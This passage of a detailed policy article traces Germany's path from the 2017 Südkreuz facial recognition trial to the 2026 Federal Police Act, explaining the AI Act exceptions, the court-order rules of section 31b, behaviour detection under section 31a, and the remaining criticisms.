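In December 2017, before the first phase of the trial was over, de Maizière was planning to introduce facial recognition nationwide. Seehofer's ministry endorsed the technology in October 2018. But until October 2026, no law clearly allowed the federal police to use it regularly. The 2026 law is much narrower than the plan de Maizière had described.

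### Plans, protests and a retreat

In June 2019, Deutsche Bahn and the federal police began the next test at Südkreuz, using software meant to detect dangerous situations rather than recognise faces. Actors lay down on the floor, left luggage unattended or walked into closed-off areas to check whether the software detected this.

Facial recognition came up again in January 2020, in an Interior Ministry draft of a new Federal Police Act that would have allowed it at 135 stations and 14 airports. Seehofer removed the clause later that month, saying there were still open questions.

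Digitalcourage kept campaigning after the trial. In 2019 it protested against Saxony's plan to use facial recognition near the border. In January 2020 the five groups called for a ban as the alliance "Gesichtserkennung stoppen" (stop facial recognition), and Seehofer backed down within weeks.

However, timing is the only evidence that connects his decision to the alliance. Saskia Esken, co-leader of the Social Democrats (SPD), also rejected the plan that month, and Seehofer's conservatives could not pass a law without SPD votes. Her opposition is probably the better explanation. The campaigners may still have had an indirect influence, because Esken objected to the false alarms, which they had been publicising since 2018.

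The reform that the Bundestag passed in 2021 failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, as Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) recounts. Its failure was not a defeat for facial recognition, because this reform also lacked the clause. The next coalition, of the SPD, Greens and Free Democrats, rejected biometric surveillance in its coalition agreement and never completed its own reform of the police law.

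Meanwhile, Digitalcourage joined Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. In 2021 the campaign started a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must consider if a million people sign it. It fell far short of a million signatures, but by then the EU was negotiating a law on the same subject.

### The European ban and its exceptions

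Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has prohibited the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places. Police can rely on the prohibition's three exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it.

Germany made use of two of the three for its federal police. The Bundestag's interior committee explained the choice in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), which also contains the text of the new section 31b:

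| What the AI Act permits | What section 31b permits |
|---|---|
| Searching for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people | The same victims, but missing people only if their life or health is in serious danger |
| Averting an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a threatened terrorist attack | Searching for people responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life or to the security of the state, and for people expected to commit terrorist offences |
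| Finding suspects and convicts in cases of listed serious crimes for which the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison | Not used |

The empty third row applies to de Maizière's example from 2017, a fugitive terrorist whose picture the police could not load into the system. Under section 31b, they still can't do so merely because the person is wanted for a past attack. They need facts suggesting that the person is dangerous now.

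Being on the police's list of "Gefährder" is probably not enough either. Section 31b requires specific facts indicating that someone will commit a terrorist offence within a foreseeable time and in a way whose general nature is already clear. The police therefore can't simply load everyone on that list in the way envisaged in the final report on the trial.

The German rule may be too broad in one respect. An urgent danger to the security of the state, such as sabotage of a government computer network, need not threaten anyone's life or involve a terrorist attack. The committee treated dangers to state security as covered by the European exceptions, but it is hard to see which exception would apply to sabotage of this kind.

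### A vote held twice

The government's bill contained no facial recognition power when it reached the Bundestag's committees in December 2025, or when six experts discussed it at a public hearing in January 2026. The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the SPD, added the power only in the committee's final session on 8 July, according to the Deutscher Bundestag report. The Bundestag voted two days later.

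The bill passed on 10 July with the coalition's votes, as taz reported in *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The SPD's parliamentary group welcomed the modernisation as "long overdue" in *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub*. Six years earlier, Esken had opposed facial recognition at stations.

Somebody then noticed that the law had received only a majority of the members present. That is enough for most laws, but this one required a majority of all members of the Bundestag, which is 316 votes. According to Hausding (2026), in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, members repeated the final vote on 25 September without a debate. This time 322 voted for the law, 134 voted against it and 118 abstained. The Bundesrat consented the same day. The repeat caused no delay because the Bundesrat had not planned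 to meet in midsummer, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung.

The Act came into force at the end of October (Amjahid, *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The federal police soon began to use some of their other new powers. In Berlin and Brandenburg, they carried out about 700 weapons checks and found 40 banned items (Bahnblogstelle, *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz sorgt für mehr Waffenkontrollen an Bahnhöfen*, 2026). They do not seem to have started live facial recognition by early December.

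### How a search works under section 31b

The police first need a court order for each person they want to find. Only senior officials can apply for one, such as the president of a federal police directorate or the head of a department at headquarters. They must tell the local court whom they are looking for, which pictures they want to use and where these come from, where and for how long they want to search, and which company's product will do the matching. The court decides without hearing the person concerned.

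An order lasts at most 72 hours. The court can renew it for up to 72 hours at a time as long as the reasons for it persist, and section 31b sets no limit on the number of renewals. If waiting for a judge would delay the search too long, the officials can order it themselves, but they must apply to the court within 24 hours. Their order lapses if the court does not confirm it within 24 hours, and the police must then delete the data.

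With an order, the police can put the person's picture and template into the reference database. They can add the reason for the search in anonymised form and warnings for the officers, for example that the person is armed or suicidal. They may not link the entry to other databases, so the software can report that somebody on the list is at a particular station but can't supply a name. It may compare templates only with live images, so the police can't use section 31b to search earlier recordings.

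Two officers must check every match separately before the police do anything further with it, and both need training in the risks of artificial intelligence. If there is no time for two checks, one officer is enough. If a match turns out to be false, the police may not store the data from the comparison.

The Federal Police must record the number of false matches. Within three months of the court's decision on each application, they must also report the application and the decision to the Federal Data Protection Commissioner and to the authority that supervises AI products. The person they searched for is normally entitled to be told afterwards.

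The law also requires the software provider to be based in the EU or in a country associated with the Schengen area. Of the three suppliers at Südkreuz, IDEMIA is French and Herta Security is Spanish, but AnyVision was an Israeli company, so the police could not buy directly from it today. The police must run the comparison themselves and may not pass the data to anyone else.

### Detecting behaviour is a separate power

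Section 31a allows software to look for weapons and for suspicious or dangerous behaviour. It resembles the 2019 test more than the one with the volunteers. The committee's examples include a punch, someone suddenly falling to the ground, someone in a railway tunnel and "train surfers" on the roof. The software may also detect that someone has spent an unusually long time at a place where people have attempted suicide.

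When the software flags something, an officer has to check whether there is a danger. If there is, the police can mark the person in the video and have the software track them automatically. They don't need a court order for any of this, and there is no 72-hour limit.

The police may not detect such behaviour using biometric data that could identify people. The ban covers detection but does not expressly mention the automatic tracking that may follow. The law also refers to tracking people in live transmissions, whereas the committee's explanation adds recordings. These details matter because they concern the point at which a system that watches behaviour could begin following a particular person.

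Politicians have not always distinguished between the two powers. In his Bundestag speech, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (Dobrindt, 2026), the interior minister defended "biometric detection in real time", arguing partly that it would help the police notice armed fights beside the tracks early. Detecting fights falls under section 31a, and the police can do it without recognising anyone's face.

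### Terrorists and abducted children

Dobrindt's other arguments do concern facial recognition. He said the technology would identify people in danger and let the police find terrorists at stations and airports and take them out of circulation. He called these places society's "axes of freedom" because, he said, there is no freedom without mobility. Pforzheimer Zeitung reports that supporters also gave the example of an abducted child in the debate about the law.

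The child is the stronger example because the danger is obvious and the police would be looking for one face, usually with a good, recent photograph from the parents. The child would have no reason to hide from the cameras, although an abductor could pull a hood over the child's head or travel by car. But only adults could volunteer at Südkreuz, so the trial did not show how well the software recognises children.

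Facial recognition helps against terrorist attacks only if the police already suspect the attacker and have a picture of them. A suspect who knows about the new law could also cover their face or avoid the station. The technology does help when the police receive a warning about a named person who is unaware of the warning, but such cases are probably rare.

In a resolution that the committee adopted along with the bill, the coalition also pointed to more than 5,600 violent offences on trains and at stations in 2025. Those offences are a good reason to have more officers at stations, and possibly to use section 31a, but they do little to justify section 31b, because hardly anyone who starts a fight on a platform will be the subject of a court order.

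The Greens wanted to rule out biometric identification in public places altogether, whether live or from recordings, which is essentially what Digitalcourage and its allies had demanded in 2020. *Entschließungsantrag* (Mihalic, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) argued that such identification restricts people's rights disproportionately and raises serious constitutional doubts. The Greens were more open to behaviour detection. They thought it could be useful against panics or brawls, but wanted independent researchers to test this at crime hotspots first.

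The sharpest criticism came from the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, where Schwarzbeck (2026) wrote in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* that each of the new technologies places everyone under general suspicion because it scans every face or judges all behaviour. He is right that the software scans every face, but "suspicion" is not quite the right word for section 31b, which directs the software at particular people for a few days.

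### Which criticisms of Südkreuz the law answers

Endstation had argued that parliament would first have to create a legal basis, which it has now done. The limits on purpose, the need for a court order and the supervision by the data protection commissioner meet much of what the Constitutional Court required for number plate checks, though the court has not ruled on section 31b.

The law should also reduce the number of false alarms, mainly because the reference database will contain so few faces. In the second phase of the trial, the three systems in OR mode wrongly flagged 0.34 percent of people when comparing them with 201 volunteers. For a single stored face, the rate would be roughly 0.0017 percent, if each face produces about the same number of false matches and the threshold stays the same. If cameras covered all 106,000 people who use Südkreuz on an average day, officers would get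 about two false alarms instead of 360.

That is easily manageable at one station. But nobody knows where an abducted child will turn up, and 50 stations as busy as Südkreuz would produce about 90 false alarms a day. Section 31b requires the police to limit the search to places where it is strictly necessary, but that could include more places when it is harder to guess where someone is.

The two-officer check addresses another gap in the trial, which did not test how officers would handle an alarm. Two people who judge the pictures separately should catch more mistakes than one. The weak point is the exception for urgent cases. People soon walk out of reach, so an officer could argue that almost every match is urgent. If courts and supervisors accept that argument, a single officer will do most of the checks.

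Section 31b sets no minimum hit rate and no maximum false hit rate. The judge learns the name of the product, but the police need not state how often it is wrong. Counting false matches will help, but the police can't calculate a rate unless they also record how many faces the software compared, which the new logging rule does not mention. No one will know how many wanted people the software missed, because wanted people, unlike the trial's volunteers, will not be carrying transponders.

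It is also still unclear whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people. The ban on storing data from false matches protects the people who were wrongly matched, but it also makes it harder to find out later who they were. Researchers would need to run another test with volunteers, this time reporting the results for each group separately.

Such a test could be part of the evaluation that the law requires. The federal police must carry out the evaluation with a scientific institution, which partly answers Endstation's complaint that no independent scientists had accompanied the trial. They must examine whether the two new powers make the public safer and how seriously they affect people's rights. However, the evaluation period begins only two years after the police start operating a system, and the new provision sets no date for the ministry's report to the Bundestag.

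The law barely restricts the scanning of passers-by. It keeps their templates out of the reference database and prohibits storing the data if one of them sets off a false alarm. But the software still has to measure every face to find the person the police are looking for. At Südkreuz, a single order could mean comparing faces about 318,000 times in 72 hours, counting people again each time they pass. Travellers have no say in this, and the police have to notify only the person they were searching for.

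FIfF predicted in 2017 that the route around the cameras would disappear in regular use, and section 31b does not provide for such a route. The section sets time limits for searches but not for the equipment, so the police could install the software permanently and switch it on whenever they have an order. This would make sense for urgent cases, but it would also make it easy to widen the use later. Parliament could add the third European exception, for suspects in serious crimes, without the police needing new cameras.

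State police have used automated video surveillance in Frankfurt since the summer of 2025, and other cities have introduced or are preparing systems that recognise faces or behaviour. Schwarzbeck reports that four days before the July vote, the Interior Ministry published a draft law that would give the domestic intelligence service access to surveillance systems. Section 31b bars the federal police from passing on facial recognition data, but a later law could change that.
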